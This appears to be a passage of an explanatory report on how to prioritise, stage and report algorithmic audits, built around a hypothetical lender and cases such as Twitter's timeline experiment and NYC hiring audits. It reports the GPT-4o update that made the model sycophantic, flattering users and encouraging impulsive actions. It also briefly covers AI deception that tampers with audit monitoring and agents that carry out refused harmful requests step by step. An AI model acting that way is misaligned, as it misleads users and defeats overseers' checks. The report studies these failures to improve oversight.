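| The model misjudges applicants in the new region | 10 | 5 | 9 | 450 |
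| Refusal letters give the wrong reasons | 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 |

The products are only a rough guide, because a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. A rare but disastrous failure scoring 10, 2 and 3 has the same product, 60, as a mild one scoring 3, 5 and 4. Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) liked FMEA's structure but noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how people and a machine-learning system affect each other. They also doubted that it would be useful before a team knows where the system will operate, a difficulty the lender has in the new region.

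FMEA also serves a different purpose from triage. It ranks the dangers a company needs to control, so a danger that is hard to detect moves up the list because it could do damage for a long time before anyone noticed. A team choosing between audits wants to know what each audit would achieve. An audit will probably miss a danger that is hard to detect, which is a reason to move that audit down the list. The same caution applies to the international risk standard ISO 31000, which, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, recommends spending effort on reducing risks in proportion to their expected harm. That is sensible advice about safeguards in general, but an audit is only one safeguard and works much better on some dangers than on others.

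### Comparing audits by the harm they avoid

A team can estimate what an audit would achieve with four numbers:

harm avoided per week = chance of a problem × chance that the audit finds it × harm if nobody finds it ÷ weeks of work

The formula assumes that the company repairs whatever the audit finds. The next table applies it to the lender's three dangers, again with invented numbers. One unit of harm is the harm of wrongly rejecting one good applicant.

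| | Fairness audit | Region audit | Letter audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Too many rejections of good applicants in group B | Misjudged applicants in the new region | Wrong reasons in refusal letters |
| Chance of a problem | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Harm | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Weeks of work | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Severity × likelihood | 20 | 60 | 5 |
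| Harm avoided | 18 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Harm avoided per week | 6 | 3 | 9.5 |

Ranking the audits by severity times likelihood puts the region audit first and the letter audit last. The order reverses when the ranking uses harm avoided per week of work, because the letter audit, though it addresses a minor harm, takes half a week and almost always works.

The weekly figure can still mislead if the audits do not all fit into the schedule. After the week of legal review, the lender has three weeks until the last useful date for a finding. If it starts with the letter audit, it will have time for the region audit but not the fairness audit, and would avoid 10.75 units of harm. The fairness audit alone would avoid 18. The best plan is to do the letter audit during the legal review, because it needs no data on race, and then do the fairness audit. Together these avoid 22.75 units.

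An audit's score also depends on how many of the problems it finds would be fixed. If the lender would fix only half of the problems found by the fairness audit, that audit's score falls from 6 to 3. A team should show the assumed share of fixes on a separate line instead of hiding it in the total. Otherwise, an audit can seem not worth doing just because managers refuse to fix the problems it would reveal.

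The formula also gives higher scores to groups that are easy to audit. Suppose the model's approval rate for good borrowers is 5 percentage points too low, both for group B as a whole and for the women under 25 within it. The lender's audit would detect the gap about 93% of the time for the whole group, but only 19% of the time for the young women. Group B has ten times as many people, but its audit scores about 49 times as high if the two audits take equally long. A team that always follows the scores will keep putting off the groups it knows least about. It can limit this by reserving part of its time, perhaps a fifth, for collecting the data that would make those audits possible.

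### When the worst danger is hard to audit

The lender ranks the region audit last, although it covers the largest of the three dangers. Before any audit, the expected harm is 85 units: 20 from unfair rejections, 60 from mistakes in the new region and 5 from wrong letters. Doing the other two audits would be a good use of the lender's time, but about 62 units would remain, 60 of them from the new region.

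If an audit gets a low score, the lender should therefore look for another safeguard. It could have loan officers review every rejection in the new region. If these reviews took a week to set up and halved the harm, they would prevent 30 units, more than all three audits combined. The lender could also restrict or delay the launch there.

Developers of AI agents already use such safeguards. Some of those Lee and colleagues interviewed made the agent ask for a person's approval before it deleted anything, and others made its actions reversible. But 17 of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the control was itself an AI model. The lender's officers might be just as unreliable. If they approved the model's rejections without much thought and prevented only 5% of the harm, their review would avoid 3 units of harm, half as much as the weak audit it replaced. A company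 that relies on a safeguard because it cannot audit a danger should at least test the safeguard.

The lender can also try to improve the region audit. Suppose two more weeks of work would get it another company's repayment records from the new region and raise the chance of finding a problem from 10% to 50%. The region audit would then avoid 30 units in four weeks, or 7.5 a week, which is more than the fairness audit would avoid per week. Four weeks is too long for this launch if the work starts after the legal review, but the lender could request the records as soon as it decides to enter a region.

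### How far to trust the scores

Small changes in these guesses can alter the order. If the chance of a problem with the letters is 30% instead of 50%, the letter audit scores 5.7 and ranks below the fairness audit. If the region audit has a 20% chance of finding a problem instead of 10%, it ties with the fairness audit at 6. Few teams could say confidently whether the chance is 10% or 20%.

Experts also have trouble ranking larger risks. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the specialists estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030, and an 18% chance from AI concentrating power in a few hands. The margins of error overlap (about 17% to 26% and 12% to 25%), so the order of the two is uncertain. Rankings also depended on the question asked.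 Overreliance on AI came eighth when the specialists named their top concerns but twentieth by rated severity, though part of that difference may arise because they rated severity only for risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

Using a language model for the scoring does not remove the problem. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, concludes that the models can suggest failures people had not considered, but that they estimate severity, likelihood and detection inconsistently and need a person to check their output.

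A team can still use uncertain scores if it gives each one as a range. If the chance of unfair rejections is between 10% and 30%, the fairness audit scores between 3 and 9. If the chance of wrong letters is between 30% and 70%, the letter audit scores between 5.7 and 13.3. The ranges overlap, so the lender should not spend a day arguing about which audit to do first. The team should also keep its guesses and compare them with what it later finds. If it gave each of 20 audits a 50% chance of finding a problem and only three did, its next guesses should be lower.

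### Who should set the scores

A product usually harms people other than those who know it best. Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists, who judged that users and the public were most exposed to AI's risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. Some practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' study wanted their company to issue a standard list of groups that each team could adapt. This would save teams from starting from scratch each time, but the researchers doubted that a list drawn up under the same business pressures would reflect the needs of marginalised groups.

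Asking the public could unexpectedly change the order of an audit. Deng and colleagues describe a survey in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while members of the US public leaned towards safety and privacy. An audit team that consults applicants may find that they care more about who sees their bank statements than about approval rates.

Different people can supply different parts of the score. Engineers and auditors are best placed to estimate how likely a problem is, how often a test would find it and how long the work would take. Ideally, someone who did not build the model would check their estimates. Applicants, or an advice charity that works with them, know more about how much harm a problem would cause.

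When the two sides disagree, averaging their harm ratings can hide how much an audit's rank depends on whose rating is used. Suppose the lender's loan officers rate the harm from wrong refusal letters at 2, because applicants can always phone to ask. A debt charity rates it at 40, because people who are given the wrong reason spend months fixing a problem that didn't cause the refusal. The letter audit scores 1.9 and ranks last with the officers' rating, but scores 38 and ranks far ahead of the others with the charity's. Whoever can delay the launch should see both ratings, choose between them and put the reason in writing.

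## Releasing before the audit is finished

A team that reaches its launch date with an audit question still unanswered can delay the launch, remove the feature in doubt, limit who can use the product or what they can use it for, release it in stages, or launch fully and monitor the results.

| Choice | Evidence it yields | Who bears the risk meanwhile | When it is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Whatever further tests can produce | People the new product would have helped | Only real use can answer the question |
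| Drop the feature | None about the feature | People who needed it | The doubt concerns the whole product |
| Restrict users or uses | Results for the people and uses allowed | The people allowed in | The fault mainly affects those left out |
| Release in stages | Results from real use, a little at a time | The first users | Nobody can undo the harm, or it appears after the last stage |
| Launch fully and monitor | The most evidence, soonest | Everyone | The harm is severe, permanent or hard to notice |

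The hypothetical lender doesn't know whether its new model will misjudge applicants in the new region. Waiting a month wouldn't help it find out, because it would still have no applicants there. It could drop automatic rejection, so that the model can only approve applications and loan officers decide the rest. It could also restrict the launch to existing customers who have moved to the region, but they have repaid the lender before and may not resemble new applicants.

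### How a staged release works

In a staged release, a company gives the product to a small share of users, waits, compares the results with limits it set beforehand, and then either widens access or stops. Suppose a product has a million users and a fault that harms one in 1,000 of them. A full launch harms 1,000 people, while a first stage with 1% of users harms about 10. But if only one in 20 of those harmed reports it, the company has about a 40% chance of receiving any reports. A small stage limits the harm but makes the fault easier to miss, so staff have to look for faults themselves rather than rely on reports.

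Each stage must last long enough for the harm to appear. If the lender doubled the share of applicants included every week, the release would reach everyone before many of the first borrowers had missed a payment. Volunteers are easy to recruit as first users and have agreed to take part, but they tend to be more enthusiastic and forgiving than a random sample.

### How a randomised comparison works

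A staged release shows what happened under the new version, but not what would have happened under the old one. If missed payments rise after a January launch, the cause may be the model or people's Christmas spending. A randomised comparison, which software companies call an A/B test, can distinguish these causes. The company randomly assigns each user to the old or new version, keeps them on it, and runs both versions over the same period, so the season affects both groups alike.

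A live comparison also gives the lender some of the missing outcomes. Some applicants whom the old model would reject receive loans because the lender randomly assigned them to the new one, and the lender learns whether they repay. It still doesn't learn whether people whom both models would reject would have repaid.

The comparison reveals large faults much sooner than small ones. Suppose 4% of the old model's borrowers miss a payment in their first six months. If the new model's figure is 12%, the lender needs about 590 applicants, split between the models, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 8,000 applications a year, that takes about four weeks. If the new model's figure is 6%, the lender needs about 6,200 applicants, which takes about 40 weeks. In both cases, the lender must then wait for the first six months of payments to fall due.

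### The Twitter timeline experiment

Twitter's best-known audit depended on a control group that the company had set up years earlier. When Twitter began ranking posts in users' home timelines with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other accounts to find out whether ranking favoured one side of politics.

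They measured how many users in each group saw posts by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means users in both groups were equally likely to see a party's posts, and 100% means users with the ranked timeline were twice as likely. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The exception was Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals.

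But when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose ranking doubles each politician's audience from 10 people to 20. If a party's two politicians reach the same people in both timelines, the party's audience also doubles, to 20. If they share 10 people in the old timeline but reach different people in the ranked one, the party's audience grows from 10 to 40. An auditor who had chosen only the individual measure would have reported no significant difference between parties.

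No test before launch could have produced these figures, because they depended on whom people followed, what politicians wrote and how millions of users responded. Twitter also could not easily have recreated the control group in 2020, because by then ranking had influenced what most users read and whom they followed. Keeping a small group on the old version therefore lets a company later answer questions that nobody asked at launch.

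Users in the experiment's control group still saw posts that people with ranked timelines had shared, so Huszár and colleagues expected the measured differences to understate the effect of ranking. The experiment also did not explain why ranking favoured the right. Twitter kept changing the ranking, partly in response to the experiment, so the result is an average over different versions of it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) later compared users' ranked and chronological timelines and found that Twitter's ranking amplified Elon Musk's account far more than any other, which no audit of the 2020 system could have shown.

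### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, it ran a live comparison that wrongly favoured the update. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed the company's review.

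The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. So did an A/B test with a small number of users, which tracked their ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and its testers' unease, and it chose to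 launch the model.

The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Testing more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. A company can miss a harm in a live experiment if that harm raises the metric it tracks. For example, a lender that tracked only its number of new loans would welcome a model that lent to people who could not repay.

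The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users for a week, it would have exposed about 5 million people instead. It might also have taken longer to notice the problem, since the earlier small test had looked good.

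OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised that behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI's accounts are credible about what it missed because they embarrass the company, but they give no figures for the A/B test and no estimate of how many people the update harmed.

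### Harm that nobody can undo or notice

OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo the decisions people had already made on the new one's advice. For some products, almost all the harm is impossible to undo by withdrawing the product. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* describe the serious and lasting psychological harm from AI-made intimate images of people who never consented. Withdrawing an image generator does not remove the images already in circulation. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A developer should test those safeguards before anyone outside the company has access. It should also test a model's safeguards before publishing the weights for download, because it can't take back the copies.

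Monitoring is also a poor substitute for an audit when the people harmed don't know it. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) describes how a Twitter user posted a picture of two politicians in 2020 and the service's image-cropping tool cut out the one with darker skin. The post spread, and Twitter turned the tool off. Anyone could repeat that test and see the result, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision. Discrimination may be invisible to users, according to the article.

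### What monitoring needs

A company that launches with a question open should have five things in place on the first day.

The lender must log each decision, along with the model version, the model's inputs and score, any change a loan officer made and, later, the outcome. Without the version number, the lender could not tell which version of the model had made a mistake.

Comparing groups also requires group labels or a substitute, such as a regular survey of a random sample of approved and rejected applicants.

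Monitoring after release needs alarm limits that suit the amount of data. Suppose the lender receives about 670 applications a month, 33 of them from group B, and sets an alarm for any month in which group B's approval rate is more than 10 points below everyone else's. Even if the model treated the groups equally, the alarm would go off by chance about once every eight months, and staff might learn to ignore it. If the true gap were exactly 10 points, the alarm would go off in only half of the months. With a full year of data, the lender could use a limit of 5 points, which would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 98% chance of catching a 10-point gap, but by then the gap would have lasted a year. The lender can use both limits, looking more closely after a monthly alarm and requiring a decision after a yearly one.

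A named person has to be responsible for responding to alarms after release. That person needs a deputy and the authority to stop the product without calling a meeting, because evidence of a problem can emerge outside working hours, as it did for OpenAI on a Sunday.

Finally, the company needs a tested way to withdraw the product. The lender should keep its old model running and rehearse switching back to it. In the new region, where it has no old model, it would need enough loan officers to decide applications by hand. Switching models does not help people already rejected, so the plan should also specify who will re-examine their applications.

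### The EU's duty to monitor

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. The European Commission must publish guidance and an optional template by 2 September 2027. Lenders that already follow EU rules on internal governance may include the monitoring of credit-scoring systems in their existing plans.

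Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination could qualify.

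A company that uses a high-risk system has its own duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for a three-year loan, because the lender would delete the record of its decision before most defaults occurred.

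It is not entirely clear when the monitoring duties start for credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duties to monitor and report incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk, the requirements that providers must monitor against, and the duties on companies that use these systems do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. In December 2026, a lender would therefore find it hard to say what the monitoring duty requires of it.

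A system already lawfully in use before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If the hypothetical lender operated in the EU and launched on schedule in early 2027, it could run the model for years without these duties. It would still have the same practical reasons to monitor it.

### A stopping rule for the new region

The lender could use the model for only the first 500 applicants in the new region and have loan officers decide all later applications by hand until the results are known. Suppose the model approves 300 of the 500 and rejects 200. The 300 borrowers' records would not show whether any of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender also makes small loans to 50 of the 200, chosen at random.

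It then fixes two limits before the first application arrives. Reaching either one stops the release.

| The lender stops if | Chance of stopping if the model works | Chance of stopping if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 300 approved borrowers miss a payment within six months | 2%, if 4% of such borrowers miss one | 83%, if 8% do |
| 23 of the 50 randomly chosen borrowers have missed no payment after six months | 1%, if 30% of rejected applicants would manage this | 98%, if 60% would |

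Fixing the limits in advance protects the lender from being misled by chance as well as by managers' wishful thinking. If its analysts ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level ten times as the data came in, and stopped at the first significant result, they would stop a sound release about 19% of the time. The first limit avoids this because it is a running count, which the lender can check daily without raising the 2% figure. A very bad model will reach the limit early. For example, if 20% of borrowers miss a payment, the 20th case will come after about 100 borrowers.

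Collecting this evidence takes time and money. At 50 applications a week, the lender needs ten weeks to reach 500 applications and another six months to see whether the last borrowers make their payments. If the model works, about 35 of the 50 random loans will have repayment problems, so the lender should keep these loans small and avoid damaging the borrowers' credit records. Borrowers who pay for six months may also still miss payments later in the three years.

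The first stage would provide little data on group B. If the group makes up 5% of applicants in the new region too, the stage would include about 25 of its members, and the margin of error on their approval rate would be about 20 percentage points.

### Is a small launch the best audit?

The argument for a small launch is that some questions can only be answered by releasing the product. The lender cannot learn how people in the new region repay without lending to someone there, and Twitter could not have used test accounts to measure its ranking's political effects. AlgorithmWatch reports that companies often carry out the best audits of recommendation systems, but few companies are credible enough for outsiders to trust the results.

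The case also assumes that the company measures the right thing, that the harm is small and repairable, and that the company will stop the release if the results are bad. The first assumption did not hold for the GPT-4o update. A promise to stop the release is hard for outsiders to check unless the company gives an auditor its stopping rule before launch.

Critics object that a small launch turns users into test subjects without their consent. The first users bear the risk, while later users get most of the benefit. A common reply is that a full launch is also an experiment, with more subjects and no comparison group. This is a good argument against a full launch, but not against delaying the launch or asking users for consent first.

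EU law only partly addresses the objection. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, it may test the system in real conditions only if the subjects give informed consent, they can withdraw at any time without penalty, and the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. The national regulator must approve the plan, though in some countries no reply within 30 days counts as approval. Waiting 30 days would use up most of the lender's six-week schedule. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. These conditions apply to tests before launch, so a company that calls its first stage a launch appears to avoid them, even though the first users face the same risk.

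Asking applicants for consent can weaken the evidence. Suppose the lender tells the first 500 applicants that it is testing a new model and lets each choose a loan officer instead. People with irregular incomes may distrust the model and choose the officer, and the lender would then learn least about the applicants the model is most likely to misjudge. But the loan matters to the person applying, and consent means little if refusing the model means going without a loan. The lender should therefore offer the choice, record who chooses an officer, and treat the results as evidence only about the applicants who stayed with the model.

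## What an unfinished audit can claim

An audit can find no problem even when one exists. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a stress test of fairness audits for medical models, lists three possible explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the test examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. The result looks the same in all three cases, so if the hypothetical lender reports only that it found no significant gap between group B and everyone else, a reader cannot tell which explanation applies.

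### How a test can fail without warning

Roy and colleagues created artificial patient records for 16 diseases and built known faults into them, so they could check whether each part of an audit gave the right answer. One part tries to determine whether a gap between groups comes from the model or from badly recorded outcomes. It takes the columns thought to stand in for group membership, replaces the disadvantaged group's values with ones typical of other patients, and measures how far the model's predictions move. It also measures how much more the predictions disagree with the recorded outcomes in that group than elsewhere. It then compares both figures with those from a matched set of records with no built-in fault. Unusually large movement suggests that the gap comes from the model, and unusually large disagreement suggests that it comes from the records. If neither is unusual, the diagnostic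 reports no material disparity.

With the right columns, the diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases. The researchers then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model was at fault, and it was wrong every time. It reported no disparity in 36 cases and attributed the disparity to the records in the other 12, with no sign of an error. Those 12 errors may do more harm, because engineers would clean the data while the faulty model stayed in use. Another 48 cases had both faults. The diagnostic can give only one answer per case, and it identified the model in 21 and the records in 27.

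The perfect score therefore shows that the method works for someone who already knows which columns to test. The lender would make the same mistake if it tested only postcodes when the model disadvantages group B through length of tenancy. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing the columns before the audit, justifying the choice and reporting it with the result.

In their comparison of age groups, the largest gap in error rates averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the outcome the model was predicting, so the minimum detectable difference was about 33 points. Reporting only "not significant" would have hidden the fact that the comparison could not reliably detect an 11-point gap.

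The researchers also tested an alarm meant to detect when a model becomes less fair after launch. It caught 40 of 48 such changes, in runs that used three randomly generated sets of patients for each disease. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from a second, which suggests that an alarm limit tuned on one population may not suit another. Three sets of artificial patients are weak evidence about real hospitals or banks, but the lender has no reason to assume that alarm limits from its old region will work in the new one.

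### What to disclose when group labels are incomplete

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) studies audits that compare several versions of a model and recommend one. The models used US census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four alternatives, most of them designed to reduce unfairness. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the steps that build and adjust the models, and counted how often the recommendation changed.

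The audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were missing. When Tomar kept all the labels and changed only the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), it changed in 53.8% of comparisons. The first figure alone therefore can't show that missing labels made the audit unstable, because the audit was unstable even with all its labels.

The study doesn't show that audits can do without labels, because Tomar kept everyone's true race and sex for the evaluation and so always knew the real gap between groups. The two percentages are also not quite comparable, because each rerun used a different sample of people as well as a different seed. A rerun on the same people would probably have changed the recommendation less often.

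The context Tomar added also changed the meaning of other figures in the study. With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. But two of the alternatives then produce exactly the same model as the ordinary method, and the audit was choosing between these identical models by alphabetical order. Counting identical models as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

One of the alternatives sets different cut-offs for different groups. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or sex, results became worse on a measure that combined race and sex. On average it reduced accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-served group, so it mostly narrowed gaps by making the model worse for everyone. An auditor following the rules would still have rejected nearly all of these cases, because only 1.7% met the audit's limit on lost accuracy.

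Tomar proposes that every audit report include nine items that would prevent such misreadings. The table shows what the lender might write if it were choosing among three models and had surveyed past applicants about their race.

| Question | Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Candidates | All three models |
| | Selection rule | The smallest approval gap among models within 1% of the highest profit |
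| | Identical candidates | Any models that make the same decisions on every application |
| How much is the comparison worth? | Effect of a rerun | How often a new random seed changes the chosen model when no labels are missing |
| | Labels available | Race known for 3,040 of 40,000 applicants |
| | Why labels are missing | 10% of approved applicants answered the survey, but only 4% of rejected ones |
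| Who bears the cost? | Combined groups | Gaps for women in group B, beside the gaps by race and by sex |
| | Worst-served group | That group's accuracy, beside the accuracy for everyone |
| | Identity of that group | Which group it is, and how often a rerun changes the answer |

Tomar argues that the standard adds little burden because it needs no demographic data beyond what a company already holds. That is true of most of the nine items, but the lender has never had complete labels, so it cannot measure the effect of a rerun as Tomar defines it. It could rerun the audit with the labels it has and disclose that they are incomplete. Tomar has not yet tested whether the nine items help regulators or other readers understand audits.

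### Grades of assurance

A report can also state how much confidence its conclusions deserve overall. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for this purpose.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and practices that differ from the documents |
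| Moderate | Months, with a partial view of the system's internals, testing logs and staff interviews | Careless safety work and selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and hidden systems |
| High | Several years, with full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment and any large undisclosed training run | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
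| Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal's rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, $1 million or more for a moderate one, and several million dollars a year for each of the two highest levels. According to the proposal, only limited assurance was achievable immediately in January 2026, but the two highest levels might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

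At the limited level, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they cannot test. The proposal's sample conclusion for a three-week audit through the system's ordinary interface is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". When stated with the audit's duration and access, this is a modest claim about what the auditors saw. Someone with more time or skill might still get the system to help. Shorter tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6, support even weaker claims.

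The lender's own team would not qualify for any of these levels, because all four require an outside auditor. The team should still state how long it worked and what it could examine.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

A finding can be correct about what the auditors examined and still mislead readers about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways this happens.

Auditors may examine the most visible product and leave a riskier one unchecked. A developer's public chatbot may have strong safeguards, for example, while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions. The lender might audit its loan model but not the separate software that freezes accounts for suspected fraud.

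The company may also change the settings around a model without changing the model itself. A chatbot can become riskier if its developer relaxes a filter or lets it use a new tool. A new approval cut-off could have a similar effect for the lender.

A system may be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out in small steps when run as an agent. At the lender, loan officers may correct the model's mistakes for any applicant who phones to complain. If members of group B phone less often, the combined process treats them worse, even if the model and the officers each pass a test.

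The last error is to treat an audit of the product as strong evidence that the model's weights are secure. A company may guard its public product well but leave the weights exposed on an internal server. Someone who steals them can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that auditors should assess the whole company. This makes sense for a developer with dozens of models and secret training runs, but a lender with one new model and six weeks cannot do it. The lender can avoid most of the harm from a narrower audit by stating exactly what it tested, including the cut-off, and listing the connected systems it did not test.

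### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine them every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

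The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's ratio is 0.8. Employers must publish ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

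The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a file of 40,000 people, that could exclude a group of 790, which is large enough for a test to detect a gap of about 5 percentage points in selection rates. In a file of 500, the rules would require a ratio for a group of 10, even though a test could reliably detect only a gap of about 45 points. A limit based on the number of people in a group would make more sense than one based on its share of the file.

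For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The omitted groups were often Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Employers have to publish the number of these applicants, which the researchers used to calculate how far the true ratios might differ from the published ones.

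Suppose a tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and the employer does not know the sex of another 200 applicants. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 450 out of 1,200, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If the tool had instead selected all 200 women, the ratio would be 1.08.

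By this method, the true value of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 100 of the 200 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82.

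An employer already knows whom its tool selected, so it could narrow the range without collecting more data. If it disclosed that the tool had selected 90 of the 200 applicants of unknown sex, at most 110 rejected women could be missing from the count. The same method would then give a lowest ratio of 0.81 instead of 0.75.

Some of the audits were even less informative. The law lets an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, which may include little or no data from its own hiring. Employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, so the pooled results may not apply to that employer. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, and one audit used scores from a random number generator.

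### Who published, and who checked

Few employers published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. According to *New Research*, Consumer Reports' summary of the *Null Compliance* study, researchers found 14 audit reports among a group of 267 employers. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

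These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it applies if an employer relies only on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can argue that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, an uncertainty that *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

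They also suspected that employers with bad results kept them private. A published audit that shows a gap could help someone sue, so a company's lawyers may consider breaking the audit law less risky than publishing. Suppose 100 employers each use one hiring tool, and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 15 of the 60 employers with better results publish them, but only 2 of the 40 with worse results do, then 88% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, although only 60% of the tools have one.

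In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same documents and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

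Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, a larger budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that automated decisions are among its priorities. These changes could help the agency find more bad or missing audits. They would not make the required audits more informative, because an employer can meet every requirement and still publish a ratio that missing data makes almost meaningless.

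### Whether audits give false assurance

Critics argue that a weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because managers, customers and regulators who believe its conclusion stop looking for problems. They say that outsiders usually can't check an audit, and that more people hear its conclusion than its limitations. They add that companies choose what to publish and often pay the auditor.

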